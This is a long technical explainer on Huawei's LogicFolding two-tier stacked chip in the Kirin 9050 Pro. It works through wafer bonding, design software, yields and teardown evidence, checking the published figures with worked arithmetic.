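A small, deliberate clock skew can make a chip faster. Suppose one path takes 330 picoseconds to reach a flip-flop, and the next path, from that flip-flop onward, takes 290. The clock must allow 330 for both. If the manufacturer delays that flip-flop's tick by 20 picoseconds, the slow path has 20 more and the fast path 20 less, so both fit into a 310-picosecond cycle. The clock can then run 6% faster with the same wires.

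A planar chip could use this method too. Tingbo He doesn't say whether the 3.1 gigahertz includes the adjustment. If it does, and the adjustment raised the clock by 5%, folding and any other changes would account for the remaining gain of about 7%. Shortening the wires by 20% could produce that gain if wires caused only about a third of the delay on the critical path. Changes to the core's design could also have contributed.

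Folding one path speeds up the clock only until another path becomes the slowest and sets the clock speed. The paths that Huawei left unfolded may now be the slowest, which could explain why the clock rose by only 13% even though some critical paths lost up to 70% of their wire. If so, Huawei could make later chips faster by folding more of the core.

### What the design software has to do

Electronic design automation (EDA) software first translates a description of the circuit into a list of cells and their connections. Other EDA programs then place each cell, build the clock tree, route the wires and check the timing of every path.

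When it places the cells, the software tries to keep the total wire length low. A common estimate is

W = Σ (Δx + Δy)

where Δx and Δy are the width and height of the smallest rectangle around the cells that one connection joins, and the sum covers all the connections. The software also has to keep the cells from overlapping, and it gives extra weight to connections on slow paths.

For a folded chip, each cell needs a tier as well as a position on it. A simple way to extend the estimate is

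W = Σ (Δx + Δy + λ·Δz)

where Δz is the number of tier boundaries that the connection crosses and λ is the cost of one crossing, expressed as a length of wire. If λ is high, the software keeps connected cells on the same tier. If it is low, the software moves them apart vertically whenever that saves sideways wire. In this form, Huawei's condition for folding becomes part of the placement itself.

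Ordinary software doesn't work this way because it assumes a single layer of transistors. To design a stacked chip with it, engineers usually assign whole modules to one die or the other and then lay out each die separately. Researchers call this "pseudo-3D". It is practical, but it fixes the division between the dies before the layout determines where the long wires will be. A gate has to stay with its module even if it would be better placed on the other die.

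Engineers divided chips this way because, when vertical connections are much further apart than the wires they join, there are too few of them to split a module cell by cell. According to the July version of Tingbo He's paper, in ZeR0's translation, the software can decide cell by cell what to place on each tier when the spacing of the connections is less than about three times that of the top metal wires. The connections in the Kirin 2026 are 1.5 micrometres apart, about twice the spacing of those wires.

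Besides placing the cells, the software must confirm that signals arrive on time when a path crosses between tiers. Wafers differ slightly, so one may have faster transistors than another, or wires with more resistance. On a planar chip, a path comes from one wafer, so its parts tend to be fast or slow together. A folded path comes from two, and Tingbo He says variation between wafers is "materially greater" than variation within one. If each wafer can be either fast or slow, the software has to check four combinations for two tiers, eight for three and sixteen for four.

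Pairing a fast tier with a slow one can be worse for timing than pairing two slow tiers. If the clock reaches a flip-flop on the slow tier late and data from the fast tier arrives early, the new value can overwrite the old one before the flip-flop captures it, an error called a hold violation. Lowering the clock speed does not help, because both signals come from the same clock tick. The designer has to add delay to the data path before the chip is made, and too much delay would use up the time that folding saved.

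Tingbo He says that variation between wafers affects clock distribution and hold margins most. The shorter clock tree reduces skew, but mismatch between the wafers can increase it. She proposes "adaptive compensation" as part of the solution. Adjusting clock skew after manufacture may be an example, since it can correct for the particular pair of wafers in a finished chip.

### The first tools for folded chips

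Two days after Huawei's keynote in May, Peking University's School of Integrated Circuits presented a prototype design tool for LogicFolding. According to TrendForce's *Peking Univ. Unveils EDA for Huawei LogicFolding* (2026), the university calls its approach "true 3D" because modules no longer belong to a fixed die. The tool optimizes the whole stack at once, including the connections between dies and the vertical paths through which heat escapes.

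The researchers tested it on open-source chip designs that they described as industry-grade. They reported 30% less total wire than with conventional design software, and better performance and heat management. The news reports do not name the designs, give their size or quantify the other two improvements.

They also leave the basis of comparison unclear. If the researchers compared a folded design with a planar one, 30% is almost exactly the reduction expected from splitting a circuit evenly across two tiers. If they compared it with a stacked design from pseudo-3D software, the 30% comes on top of whatever stacking had already saved. That would be a much more impressive result, and it would mean that better software could shorten wires about as much as adding the second tier does.

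Tom's Hardware's *Chinese university builds 3D chip design tool tailored to Huawei's ‘LogicFolding’ architecture* doubts that the university's result shows much about commercial chips yet. Chipmakers usually trust a design tool only after years of development and thousands of finished designs, and the software has to fit each factory's detailed rules. The American companies Synopsys and Cadence sell tools for stacked chips, but Tom's Hardware says these are for combining separate dies in a package, not for dividing the logic of one circuit. They and Siemens EDA hold more than 80% of the Chinese market. The United States restricted exports of this software in 2025 and then lifted the restrictions, so Huawei has a reason to want Chinese tools even where foreign ones would work.

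Huawei developed its own tools rather than wait for the university's prototype to become a product. In May, Tingbo He wrote that her team's preliminary internal tools had given useful results. She still called a set of tools designed for folding "the single most important enabling investment for the next decade".

On 1 September, Diao Yanqiu, the chief information officer of Huawei's semiconductor business, published a list of the Chinese tools that Huawei had used for its first folded chip. The list, titled "τ EDA V0.1", covers every stage from planning the architecture to the final checks before manufacture, according to 紫牛新闻's *合见工软发布下一代EDA智能体及三维设计产品* (2026). Diao said that the Chinese tools for simulating and verifying a circuit had overtaken foreign ones in speed and capacity. He made no such comparison in the report for placing cells in three dimensions, which is a different task. The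 list doesn't show that Huawei used only Chinese software.

UniVista, a Shanghai company on the list of suppliers, launched a commercial tool for folded chips on the same day. 快科技's *国产EDA再突破！国内首款三维芯片物理设计工具发布* (2026) reports that UniVista 3DIC Designer automatically divides a circuit between two or three dies and places individual cells across them. UniVista says the tool can handle chips with a billion gates while limiting hot spots and keeping the dies equal in area. The company has not published wire lengths or clock speeds for a test design. The launch came six days before Huawei unveiled the Kirin 9050 Pro, far too late for the finished tool to have shaped that chip. The UniVista products that Huawei listed were its simulator and debugger.

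## How are the layers joined, and what can go wrong?

The two tiers of a folded chip start out on separate wafers, which are silicon discs that each hold hundreds of chips. A factory joins the finished wafers by hybrid bonding and then cuts the pair into chips. Many other stacked chips connect their dies with tiny balls of solder. Solder spreads sideways when it melts, so the balls are usually tens of micrometres apart to keep them from touching. Huawei's connections are 1.5 micrometres apart, which is far too close for solder.

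### From two wafers to one

The factory first finishes the transistors and wiring on both wafers. Above the wiring it adds a last layer of insulator, usually a glass-like silicon compound, with copper pads set into it. Bonding then takes five steps:

1. The factory polishes each wafer until the insulator is smooth to within about a nanometre. The copper pads end up a few nanometres lower than the insulator around them.
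2. It exposes both surfaces to a plasma, an electrically charged gas, and rinses them with water. This leaves the insulator covered with pairs of oxygen and hydrogen atoms, which attract those on another surface treated in the same way.
3. A machine turns one wafer face down above the other and uses cameras to line up marks on the two.
4. The machine presses the wafers together at one point, usually the centre. The insulators stick there at room temperature, and the contact spreads to the edge within seconds. The copper pads do not touch yet.
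5. The factory heats the pair. The insulators form strong chemical bonds, while the copper expands until the pads meet. Copper atoms then move across the boundary, and each pair of pads becomes one piece of metal.

The connection depends on how far the copper pads sit below the insulator's surface after polishing. Copper expands by about 17 millionths of its length per degree, while the insulator hardly expands at all. A pad one micrometre thick therefore grows by at least 5 nanometres when the factory heats it by 300 degrees. If two facing pads each start 3 nanometres below the surface, they meet and press together, but if they each start 20 nanometres below, a gap remains and the connection fails. Copper that sticks out above the surface is also a problem because it holds the insulators apart.

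*华为更新韬定律论文，首次详细公开逻辑折叠工艺参数* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper Economic Observer, says the heating step for Huawei's chip reaches 300 to 350 degrees Celsius. Finished transistors and copper wiring can survive that. The report also says the factory grinds away most of the silicon before bonding. The newspaper may have the order wrong, because factories usually grind after bonding, since a wafer only micrometres thick needs the other wafer to support it.

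A factory could avoid bonding by building the second layer of transistors directly on top of the first, a method called sequential 3D integration. In theory, this lets designers divide a circuit even more finely. But the heat needed to make the upper transistors can damage the lower ones, which is why Tingbo He rejects the method for now, according to ZeR0's translation of her July paper.

### Whole wafers or single dies

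Huawei uses wafer-to-wafer bonding, which joins two whole wafers before cutting them into chips. The alternative is to cut up one wafer first and place its dies one at a time on the other. A 300-millimetre wafer holds about 525 dies the size of the Kirin 9050 Pro, so aligning the two wafers once replaces about 525 separate placements. Bonding before cutting also keeps dust from the saw off the polished surfaces.

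Two whole wafers line up only if their dies have the same size and spacing. A smaller die would still take up the full space of its larger partner, wasting the silicon around it. The teardown evidence fits this requirement. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) reports that the chip-analysis firm Kurnal Insights found that both dies measure 11.13 by 10.84 millimetres, or 120.65 square millimetres each.

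The other drawback is that the factory cannot leave out bad dies. Each die bonds to whatever lies opposite it, so a working die may be permanently joined to a faulty one. A manufacturer that places dies individually can test them first and use only those that work, which is part of the reason for dividing chips into smaller pieces. *多芯粒 2.5D/3D集成技术研究与应用现状* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a review of stacked and side-by-side packaging, credits such packaging with overcoming the falling yields and sharply rising costs of integrated chips. Huawei gives up much of that benefit in exchange for finer connections.

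### Alignment and the gear ratio

The overlay error is the distance by which a pad misses the centre of the one opposite. Tingbo He gives a figure of less than 0.5 micrometres in her May paper, but does not give the size of the pads. If they are 0.75 micrometres wide with gaps of the same width, an error of 0.5 micrometres would leave an overlap 0.25 micrometres wide, a third of the pad, and the same width of insulator between the pad and its wrong neighbour. The connection would work, but with little margin. At the 1-micrometre pitch of the 2027 test silicon, the same error would make pads of the same proportions miss each other completely, so Huawei will need better alignment as well as smaller pads.

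Hybrid bonding can achieve a much finer pitch than the 1.5 micrometres Huawei claims. The Belgian research institute imec has demonstrated wafers bonded at a pitch of 250 nanometres, according to the VLSI Symposium's *2025 年度 VLSI 技术与电路研讨会的技术亮点* (2025). Fine-pitch bonding is harder in a mass-produced phone chip. Futurum Group's *Does Huawei's Tau Scaling Law Challenge the Logic Leadership of Intel* treats Huawei's claim as significant if the company can sustain that pitch at scale.

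Whether a pitch is fine enough depends on the wires it has to connect. The gear ratio compares the two:

gear ratio = bonding pitch / pitch of the top metal wires

Tingbo He puts the top metal pitch at about 720 nanometres, so the gear ratio of the first folded chip is 1.5 / 0.72, or about 2.1. That is below the limit of about 3 for dividing a circuit cell by cell, though she considers a ratio of 1 ideal. (The very top wires of the planar Kirin 9030 Pro are 4,600 nanometres apart. Her figure must therefore describe a finer layer, or the folded chip must end its wiring at one.)

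| Gear ratio | Bonding pitch | Connections per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 micrometres | 1.9 million |
| 2.1 (first folded chip) | 1.5 micrometres | 444,000 |
| 3 | 2.16 micrometres | 214,000 |
| 14 | 10 micrometres | 10,000 |

A high gear ratio wastes wiring because most wires have no pad directly above them. Suppose 100 parallel wires in the top metal layer must cross to the other tier. Spaced 720 nanometres apart, they form a bundle 72 micrometres wide. With a gear ratio of 1, each wire has a pad directly above it, so the whole bundle can cross in one row. With a pad pitch of 1.5 micrometres, only 48 pads fit across the bundle, so the crossing needs three rows. With a pitch of 10 micrometres, only seven fit, and the crossing needs about 15 rows, extending about 150 micrometres along the bundle.

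Most of the wires then have to run sideways to reach their pads and back again on the other tier. These detours add resistance and capacitance, and they take up space that other wires could use. Tingbo He calls this "bird-cage" routing and writes that it effectively vanishes at a ratio of 1. That is why the target for later chips is 720 nanometres, the pitch of the top metal layer.

### What do 50 million connections do?

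Huawei's count of about 50 million connections agrees with the measured size of the chip. If the pads form a square grid 1.5 micrometres apart, the number per square millimetre is

(1,000 / 1.5)² ≈ 444,000

and a die of 120.65 square millimetres has room for about 54 million. Huawei's figure is 7% lower, which leaves some space for the edges of the die, or may just reflect rounding. The pitch and the count both come from Huawei, but the die size comes from an outside firm, so the agreement is a modest independent check.

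Only 10 to 15% of the connections carry signals, which leaves at least 42 million others. Neither Huawei's published figures nor the teardown reports break these down by purpose, but the way the bond works suggests several uses.

Some of the 40 million pads must carry power and the return current, since the upper tier has no other supply, but supplying power would not require so many. If the upper tier drew 10 amperes, a high estimate for a phone, and 20 million pads brought the current in while the other 20 million returned it, each would carry half a millionth of an ampere. A copper pad of this size could carry at least a thousand times as much. Designers do spread power pads widely, because every part of a tier needs a nearby supply and because a power or ground pad between two signals reduces interference, but they would still need far fewer than 40 million.

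Many of the rest are probably dummy pads, which connect to no circuit. Copper and insulator wear down at different rates during polishing, so an area with few pads would end up at a different height from an area with many. Factories therefore fill the whole surface with an even pattern of pads. Dummy pads also conduct heat between the tiers better than the insulator does. Other pads may be spares that replace faulty signal connections.

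The signal connections are so much sparser than the pitch suggests that, if spread evenly, they would be about 4 to 5 micrometres apart. The fine grid still helps, because a designer can pick the pad closest to each wire and use nearly all the pads where many signals cross close together.

Huawei's figure of 125 terabytes per second for traffic between the dies also looks low for 5 million signal connections. That is 200 million bits per second per connection, while a connection that carried a new bit on every tick of a 3.1-gigahertz clock would carry 3.1 billion. Most signals in a circuit do not change on every tick, and some parts of the chip run at slower clocks. Huawei may also have counted only the main data routes. In either case, a shortage of connections does not appear to limit folding in this chip.

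### How power reaches the far tier

The two dies meet with their wiring layers face to face, so the silicon of each is on the outside. The lower die sits between the upper one and the package substrate, the small circuit board that links the chip to the phone. Power for the upper die passes through the lower die's silicon in a through-silicon via (TSV), then through the lower die's wiring, a bonded pad and the upper die's wiring. Signals between the upper die and the rest of the phone take the same route.

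The lower die needs these vias too, because its silicon separates its transistors from the package. Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that the hardware-review channel Geekerwan had a laboratory slice the chip open and counted about 80,000 vias. The chip therefore has roughly 600 bonded pads for every via.

Tingbo He says the vias have a width and keep-out zone of under 1.5 micrometres and a pitch of under 6 micrometres. Factories can usually etch holes like these about ten times as deep as they are wide, so the silicon of the lower die is probably no more than about 15 micrometres thick. The vias also run through most of the lower die's wiring layers, ending one layer below the top, so the wires in those layers have to go around them.

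A via needs a keep-out zone because its copper shrinks more than the surrounding silicon as the chip cools after manufacture. The copper pulls on the silicon, which can change how fast nearby transistors switch. According to Bùi, these zones take up about 8% of the usable area of the lower die.

Eight percent of the die is much more area than Huawei's dimensions would suggest. It comes to 9.7 square millimetres, or 121 square micrometres per via, which is a square 11 micrometres on a side. A via 1.5 micrometres wide with 1.5 micrometres of clearance all round would fit in a square 4.5 micrometres on a side, and 80,000 of those would take up only 1.3% of the die. Huawei's dimensions may be for the smallest vias its suppliers can make rather than the ones in this chip, or the designers may have left extra room around groups of vias. Geekerwan may also have missed some vias in its count or estimated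 the area roughly. The 8% figure is the best available, but it will remain uncertain until someone publishes the measured width of the vias.

The lost silicon is on the die that holds mainly cache and input/output circuits, which Geekerwan identifies as the lower die. Geekerwan also believes SMIC makes this die on N+2, the older of the two processes, so the lost silicon is probably the cheaper kind.

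### Warped wafers, dust and uneven speed

According to *华为何庭波更新韬定律论文* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Tingbo He's September paper lists several remaining manufacturing problems: stress between the tiers, polishing and cleaning, warped wafers, and alignment. TrendForce says these need another three to five years of work.

Wafers warp because the metal and insulator layers on them pull on the silicon with different force. The bonding machine can press a bowed wafer flat, but this stretches it slightly and moves the pads near the edge outwards. A stretch of one part in a million shifts the pads at the edge of a 300-millimetre wafer by 0.15 micrometres. Silicon also expands by 2.6 parts per million per degree, so if one wafer is a degree warmer than the other, the pads at the edge miss each other by 0.39 micrometres. That would use up most of Huawei's allowance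 of 0.5 micrometres, leaving little for other errors.

Because wafers are stiff, a dust particle one micrometre high can hold their surfaces apart over an area many times wider than the particle. An unbonded patch 100 micrometres across would cover about 3,500 pads, of which 350 to 500 might carry signals.

Even when the bond is perfect, one wafer can be faster than the other, which upsets the timing of folded paths. Factories process wafers in batches called lots, and wafers from the same lot tend to be similar because they went through the same machines at nearly the same time. If both layers use the same process, the manufacturer could take both wafers from one lot, or from lots with matching speeds.

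The Kirin 9050 Pro probably makes this harder. Bùi reports that the computing die comes from SMIC's N+3 process and the other from N+2, though neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed it. This seems to conflict with Tingbo He's statement that the folded chip and its predecessor use the same node, unless she meant only the computing die. If the teardown is right, the two wafers can't come from the same lot, and a change in one process won't show up in the other. The factory can still measure test transistors on each wafer before bonding and pair fast wafers with fast ones.

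TechSoda describes an AMD chip, the MI450X, with one TSMC process on the upper layer and another on the lower, so 快科技's *麒麟9050 Pro拆开后完整展示韬定律* (2026) is wrong to call the combination of two processes in one stack unprecedented. But a difference in speed between the two processes matters more when a single critical path runs through both dies, as it can in LogicFolding.

### How yields multiply

Yield is the share of chips that work. A folded chip works only if both dies work and the bond between them does too, so

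Y_folded = Y_upper × Y_lower × Y_bond

A common estimate for the yield of one die is

Y = e^(−D·A)

where D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. Huawei and SMIC do not publish D. Suppose it is 0.2, and suppose 95% of the bonds succeed. The planar Kirin 9030 Pro, at 140 square millimetres, would then have a yield of 76%. Each die of the folded chip is smaller and would do slightly better, at 79%. But the chance that two such dies both work is 0.79 × 0.79, or 62%, and with the bond it falls to 59%.

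The number of good chips per wafer shows what this does to the cost:

| | Wafers used | Good chips | Good chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planar chip of 140 mm² | 1 | 340 | 340 |
| Folded chip, whole wafers bonded | 2 | 310 | 155 |
| Folded chip, tested dies placed one by one | 2 | 390 | 195 |
| Planar chip of 241 mm², same total silicon as the folded chip | 1 | 155 | 155 |

On these assumptions, a folded chip uses about 2.2 times as much wafer as the older planar chip. Testing the dies before joining them would give about a quarter more good chips from the same wafers, if placing the dies one at a time worked equally well.

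The last row of the table is the fairer comparison for folding itself. The folded chip contains 1.7 times as much silicon as its predecessor, and a single large chip with that much silicon would also yield about 155 per wafer. Bonding two untested dies is as risky as making one die of their combined size, because a defect in either ruins the whole chip. Folding therefore doesn't waste much more silicon than building a bigger chip would, but it adds the cost of bonding, grinding and making the vias.

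Real yields could be better than this simple model suggests. Defects often cluster near the edge of a wafer, so bad dies fall opposite other bad dies more often than they would by chance. The factory can also test the wafers before bonding and pair those whose bad dies line up, though the best match for defects may not be the best match for speed. An older process also usually has fewer defects. If the N+2 die had half as many per square centimetre, 70% of the pairs would work before bonding losses, instead of 62%.

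Economic Observer reports that each added wafer needs another full round of lithography, deposition and polishing, which nearly doubles the use of equipment and materials. That is right for adding a second tier, but a third would increase use by half.

### What does Huawei's figure of about 100% cover?

Huawei's yield figure of about 100% "with smart redundancy" appears to describe the vertical connections after repair, not finished chips. In her May paper, Tingbo He lists it beside the bonding pitch, alignment and via dimensions. She gives a via failure rate of under 100 per million and a repair rate of 99.9%. Silicon Semiconductor, reporting on her keynote, attributes both rates to redundancy.

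Her claim about the vias is consistent with the arithmetic. With 80,000 vias and 100 failures per million, an average chip would have eight faulty ones. Without repair, only about 3 chips in 10,000 would have none. If 99.9% of the faults can be repaired, an average of 0.008 remain per chip, and about 99.2% of chips have no faulty vias. "About 100%" is then a fair description, but it depends entirely on the repairs.

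The bonded pads need to be far more reliable because there are so many of them. At the same failure and repair rates, chips with 5 million signal connections would average 0.5 unrepaired faults each, and only about 61% of chips would have none. For 99% of chips to have none at the same repair rate, no more than about 2 pads in a million could fail. Tingbo He gives no separate failure rate for the pads.

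She also does not explain how the redundancy works. One simple method is to give each signal two pads side by side, so that the connection fails only if both do. Another is to include spare connections and small switches that redirect a signal when a test finds a fault. Power connections need less redundancy because thousands of them share the current. But if dust leaves an unbonded patch, any spares inside it fail too, so spares would have to be some distance away, which would lengthen the signal's route.

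Outsiders have not measured the packaging yield. Taog_1575, an online chip commentator cited by IT之家, infers that the yield may still be low from the fact that Huawei uses the chip only in the Mate 90 Pro Max and the models above it. This is weak evidence, since Huawei might also reserve the chip for expensive phones because it costs more to make, because production capacity is short, or to set those phones apart. According to IT之家, the research firm Bernstein thinks yield and heat still need engineering work before stacked chips can reach very large volumes, though it calls the chip an underrated breakthrough.

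### Where the bonding machines come from

Chinese packaging companies do most of the stacking for LogicFolding, according to Economic Observer, which does not name them. B.W. Yang, a professor at Taiwan's National Tsing Hua University, told TechSoda that export controls shaped Huawei's choice of method. He said the United States, the Netherlands and Japan strictly control machines that place single dies, while wafer-to-wafer machines are easier to get. He named the Austrian company EVG as the main advocate of the wafer-to-wafer method, but it is unclear who supplied the packaging companies' machines.

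Yang also said that money from the third phase of China's state semiconductor fund had helped two Chinese equipment makers, Naura and Piotech, supply bonding tools precise enough for the 1.5-micrometre pitch. That would give Huawei a domestic alternative if Austria's exports stopped. He did not say which company's machines bonded the Kirin 9050 Pro.

His account is plausible, but some of its details do not match the chip. He said that a chip of 4 square centimetres would go from about 12,000 connections to over 1 million, but a chip that size with connections on a 1.5-micrometre grid would have 178 million. A million connections would mean a pitch of about 20 micrometres, so his figures may come from an older kind of stacked chip, and he may not have had direct knowledge of Huawei's production. Huawei also had a technical reason to bond whole wafers, since Tingbo He presents it as the mature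 way to get a low gear ratio. Export controls and engineering could both have led to that choice.

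## Which logic, memory and analog circuits go on which layer?

Once a factory can join two tiers finely enough, designers have to decide which circuits go on each. Tingbo He's definition of LogicFolding covers digital, memory and analog circuits, and a second tier helps each of them differently. Huawei has published results for logic and memory but almost nothing for analog. Images of the inside of the Kirin 9050 Pro, which appeared in the autumn of 2026, also raised the question of how much of the chip's logic Huawei actually folded.

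### Logic: critical paths and the on-chip network

Huawei spreads the digital logic gates of selected critical paths over both tiers. Tingbo He says circuit designers can treat the two tiers as "a single continuous fabric".

A designer can fold such a path in more than one way. If the flip-flops at both ends stay on the upper tier and some of the gates between them move to the lower one, the signal crosses the bond twice, but both flip-flops get their clock from the same wafer. If the flip-flop at the end of the path moves down too, the signal crosses only once, but the clock has to reach both tiers at almost the same moment. Tingbo He leaves this choice open in her May description of the method.

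Huawei also folded the network-on-chip, which carries data between the large blocks. In the Kirin 9050 Pro, it connects the graphics processor, the neural processing unit, the caches and, according to TrendForce (2026), nine processor cores. Routers at the network's junctions send each packet of data towards its destination over wide bundles of parallel wires.

Tingbo He reports that building the network's data path across both tiers cut its footprint by 55% and made the power supply steadier. TechNode's *Huawei unveils Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026) repeats the figure among Huawei's claims for the finished product.

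Most of that saving is simple geometry. A bundle of 1,000 wires spaced 148 nanometres apart is 148 micrometres wide. With 500 wires on each tier, one half above the other, the bundle is only 74 micrometres wide, although no wire has become any shorter. An even split therefore halves the footprint by itself. A reduction of 55% means that each tier holds 45% of the original area, or 90% for the two together. The remaining 10% probably consists of repeaters that the network no longer needs. (If Huawei meant the total area on both tiers, the saving would be far more impressive, but "footprint" normally means the area seen from above.)

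Tingbo He doesn't explain why the power supply became steadier. The repeaters in a wide bundle often switch at the same moment, and the burst of current briefly lowers the voltage around them. One likely reason for the improvement is that two tiers spread that current over two sets of power wires.

### Memory: word lines and bit lines

An SRAM array is a grid of cells that each store one bit. Four of a cell's six transistors hold the bit, and the other two connect the cell to the wires that read and write it. A word line runs along each row and switches on the connecting transistors of every cell in it. A pair of bit lines runs down each column and carries the data in or out. Reading takes five steps:

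1. The array charges both bit lines in every column to the same voltage.
2. A decoder works out which row holds the requested data and raises the voltage on that row's word line.
3. Each cell in the row connects to its two bit lines and begins to discharge one of them. Which one depends on whether the cell holds a 0 or a 1.
4. When the two bit lines differ by about a tenth of a volt, a sense amplifier at the end of the column detects the difference and turns it into a full-strength signal.
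5. The array sends the requested bits to the processor core.

The third step is slow because the transistors in a memory cell are among the smallest on the chip, while the bit line is long and every cell in the column adds capacitance to it. The time is roughly

t = C · ΔV / I

where C is the capacitance of the bit line, ΔV the voltage difference that the sense amplifier needs and I the current that the cell can draw. With illustrative values of 256 cells per column, 0.2 femtofarads per cell, a tenth of a volt and 20 microamperes, the step takes 256 picoseconds. That is most of a clock cycle at 3.1 gigahertz. With 128 cells per column it takes 128 picoseconds.

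Recharging the bit line afterwards takes about C · V · ΔV of energy, where V is the supply voltage, so halving the line also halves this energy. Halving the word line improves speed even more, because it halves both resistance and capacitance and so cuts the RC delay to a quarter. A shorter word line also wastes less energy, because it switches on fewer cells, and every cell in the selected row discharges a bit line even if its data wasn't requested.

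Designers of planar chips could also shorten these lines by dividing a memory into many small arrays. But each array needs its own decoder and sense amplifiers, which take up space without storing data. This makes the whole memory larger, and data has to travel further between the arrays and the core. Folding makes small arrays more attractive because some of them can sit above or below the circuits they serve.

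Cutting a bit line in half and stacking the two halves helps only if each half has its own sense amplifier. If a bonded pad joins the halves, a cell still has to discharge the capacitance of all 256 cells, plus that of the pad.

The pad spacing also makes it hard to connect individual word lines and bit lines across the bond. A memory cell in a 7-nanometre-class process covers about 0.027 square micrometres, so a grid with a pitch of 1.5 micrometres has one pad for about every 83 cells. An array of 256 rows and 256 columns has 768 word lines and bit lines, but only about 790 pads fit above it. Connecting every line would use almost all of them, whereas only 10 to 15% of the pads in this chip carry signals. Addresses, data and control signals for the same array would need perhaps 150 pads. Huawei therefore probably keeps each small array whole on one tier and uses the second tier to bring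 the array closer to the circuits around it.

Huawei's Tingbo He said at the May keynote, according to Silicon Semiconductor, that wires and communication cause more than 70% of the delay in a modern one-megabit SRAM array. Such an array is around 200 micrometres wide, so signals travel similar distances to those in a large logic block. She said folding had moved the arrays, their supporting circuits and the processor cores closer together.

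She reports that folding raised the SRAM's operating frequency by more than 40% and reduced the energy per bit, but she doesn't say how much energy it saved. A 40% higher frequency means 29% less time per access. If wires and communication caused 70% of the old delay, that part must have fallen by about 41%. Ideal folding cuts the delay of a plain wire by 50% and that of a wire with repeaters by 29%, so 41% is plausible for a mixture of the two.

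Huawei has not specified the array size or voltage for the 40% increase in memory speed, or whether the planar array in the comparison had the same internal layout. The clock of the fastest core rose by only 13%, presumably because other paths now limit it.

Memory also suits a separate tier because it gains little from a newer process. TSMC's densest SRAM cell shrank from 0.027 square micrometres in its 7-nanometre process to 0.021 in its 5-nanometre process, then stayed the same size in N3E, a version of its 3-nanometre process. Logic became much denser over the same period. A manufacturer therefore gives up less density by putting caches on an older, cheaper wafer than by putting logic there.

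### Analog: circuits that stay large

Analog circuits work with continuously varying voltages and currents instead of only 0s and 1s. On a phone chip, they include clock generators, temperature sensors and parts of the radio. Input and output drivers, which send signals to other chips, carry digital data but pose many of the same design problems.

The clock generator is usually a phase-locked loop (PLL), which starts with a slow, steady signal from a quartz crystal outside the chip. Phones often use a 38.4-megahertz crystal, so the PLL multiplies that frequency by about 81 to reach 3.1 gigahertz. An oscillator on the chip produces the fast signal, a divider lowers its frequency by the same factor, and a comparator checks the result against the crystal's signal. The comparator adds charge to a capacitor if the oscillator is slow and removes charge if it is fast, and the capacitor's voltage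 corrects the oscillator's frequency.

That capacitor cannot shrink much, for two reasons. Its capacitance depends mostly on its area and its insulator, which finer lithography does little to improve. And heat makes the electrons in any circuit move at random, which causes a voltage noise on a capacitor of about

v = √(kT / C)

where k is Boltzmann's constant (a fixed number from physics that relates temperature to energy), T the temperature and C the capacitance. At room temperature the noise is 64 microvolts for a capacitor of one picofarad and 129 microvolts for one a quarter of that size. In a PLL, noise makes some clock ticks arrive early and others late. The logic then has less time it can count on in each cycle.

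Small transistors are also a problem for analog circuits. Two transistors of the same design always differ slightly, and the typical difference is inversely proportional to the square root of their gate area, so halving it takes four times the area. A logic gate tolerates this mismatch because it only has to distinguish a high voltage from a low one. An analog circuit often compares two currents or voltages directly, so its designer uses large transistors to keep the mismatch small.

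Output drivers are large because they must meet electrical requirements that don't change with a finer manufacturing process. A wire leading out of the package has a capacitance of several picofarads, roughly a thousand times that of a logic gate's input, and charging it quickly takes a wide transistor. Memory chips and other parts also need fixed voltages, often higher than the core's supply, and these higher voltages require transistors with thicker insulation. Each external connection also needs protection against static electricity, which can briefly send about an ampere through it.

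Unlike logic, analog circuits may therefore run no faster with a second tier, but moving them off the denser wafer can free expensive space there. Splitting a single analog circuit between tiers would often make it worse, because two transistors match best side by side on the same wafer, and a long vertical link can pick up noise from nearby digital signals. The lower tier also suits drivers because it is next to the package, so their signals don't have to cross the bond.

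It is unclear how much of this applies to Huawei's chip. Tingbo He includes analog circuits in her definition, but the results she lists for the Kirin 2026 concern logic, clock distribution, the on-chip network and SRAM. She gives no example of a folded analog circuit and no area, speed or power figure for one. Her phrase about dividing analog circuits "across vertically stacked active tiers" would be accurate even if Huawei had only moved whole clock generators and drivers to the lower tier. The teardown evidence suggests that Huawei mostly did this.

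### What the teardowns found

Kurnal Insights published the first photographs of the chip's two dies on 30 September 2026. Each die covers about 120.65 square millimetres, so the chip takes up 14% less room in the phone than the planar Kirin 9030 Pro, although it contains more silicon. According to IT之家, the dies have clearly separate functions, with the main computing logic on one and SRAM and caches on the other. It labels the photographs "Logic Die" and "SRAM Die".

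Such photographs clearly show where the large blocks are. SRAM arrays look like neat rectangles because they repeat the same cell thousands of times, while logic has an irregular texture. An expert can often recognize a processor core or a graphics unit from its outline and position. But a photograph of a whole die doesn't show what an individual gate does or which gates connect to the other die.

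Geekerwan used its laboratory cross-section to reconstruct the inside of the chip in three dimensions. Bùi reports that Geekerwan found the computing circuits on the upper die, and caches, input/output circuits and PLLs on the lower one. This is the only public evidence so far about where the analog circuits are.

Geekerwan also found that the large blocks are split between the two dies. In the fastest processor core, most of the execution units, which carry out arithmetic and other instructions, are on the upper die. The core's level 1 and level 2 caches are on the lower die, directly beneath the load/store units, which fetch data from memory and write it back. A core looks for data first in its small, fast level 1 cache and then in the larger, slower level 2. The graphics processor, image processor, neural processing unit and modem follow the same pattern.

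The planar Kirin 9030 Pro had to fit all of this side by side. Notebookcheck describes an annotated photograph of the chip that shows the processor cores, graphics, modem and other blocks on one die, with a 12-megabyte system cache that the blocks share and several slices of level 3 cache around it.

The logic die may come from the N+3 process and the cache die from N+2, but neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. IT之家 credits the theory to the chip commentator Taog_1575, who inferred it from Kurnal's photographs. Bùi reports that Geekerwan reached the same conclusion, but Geekerwan also used Kurnal's photographs, so the agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems.

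The theory makes economic sense, because caches and analog circuits lose the least from being made on an older process, but proving it would take finer measurements. Photographs of whole dies usually come from optical microscopes, which cannot resolve features much smaller than the wavelength of light, around 500 nanometres. In N+3, the transistor fins and the lowest wires both have a pitch of only about 32 nanometres. A laboratory could measure these pitches on both dies of the new chip with an electron microscope, but Bùi's report includes no such measurements.

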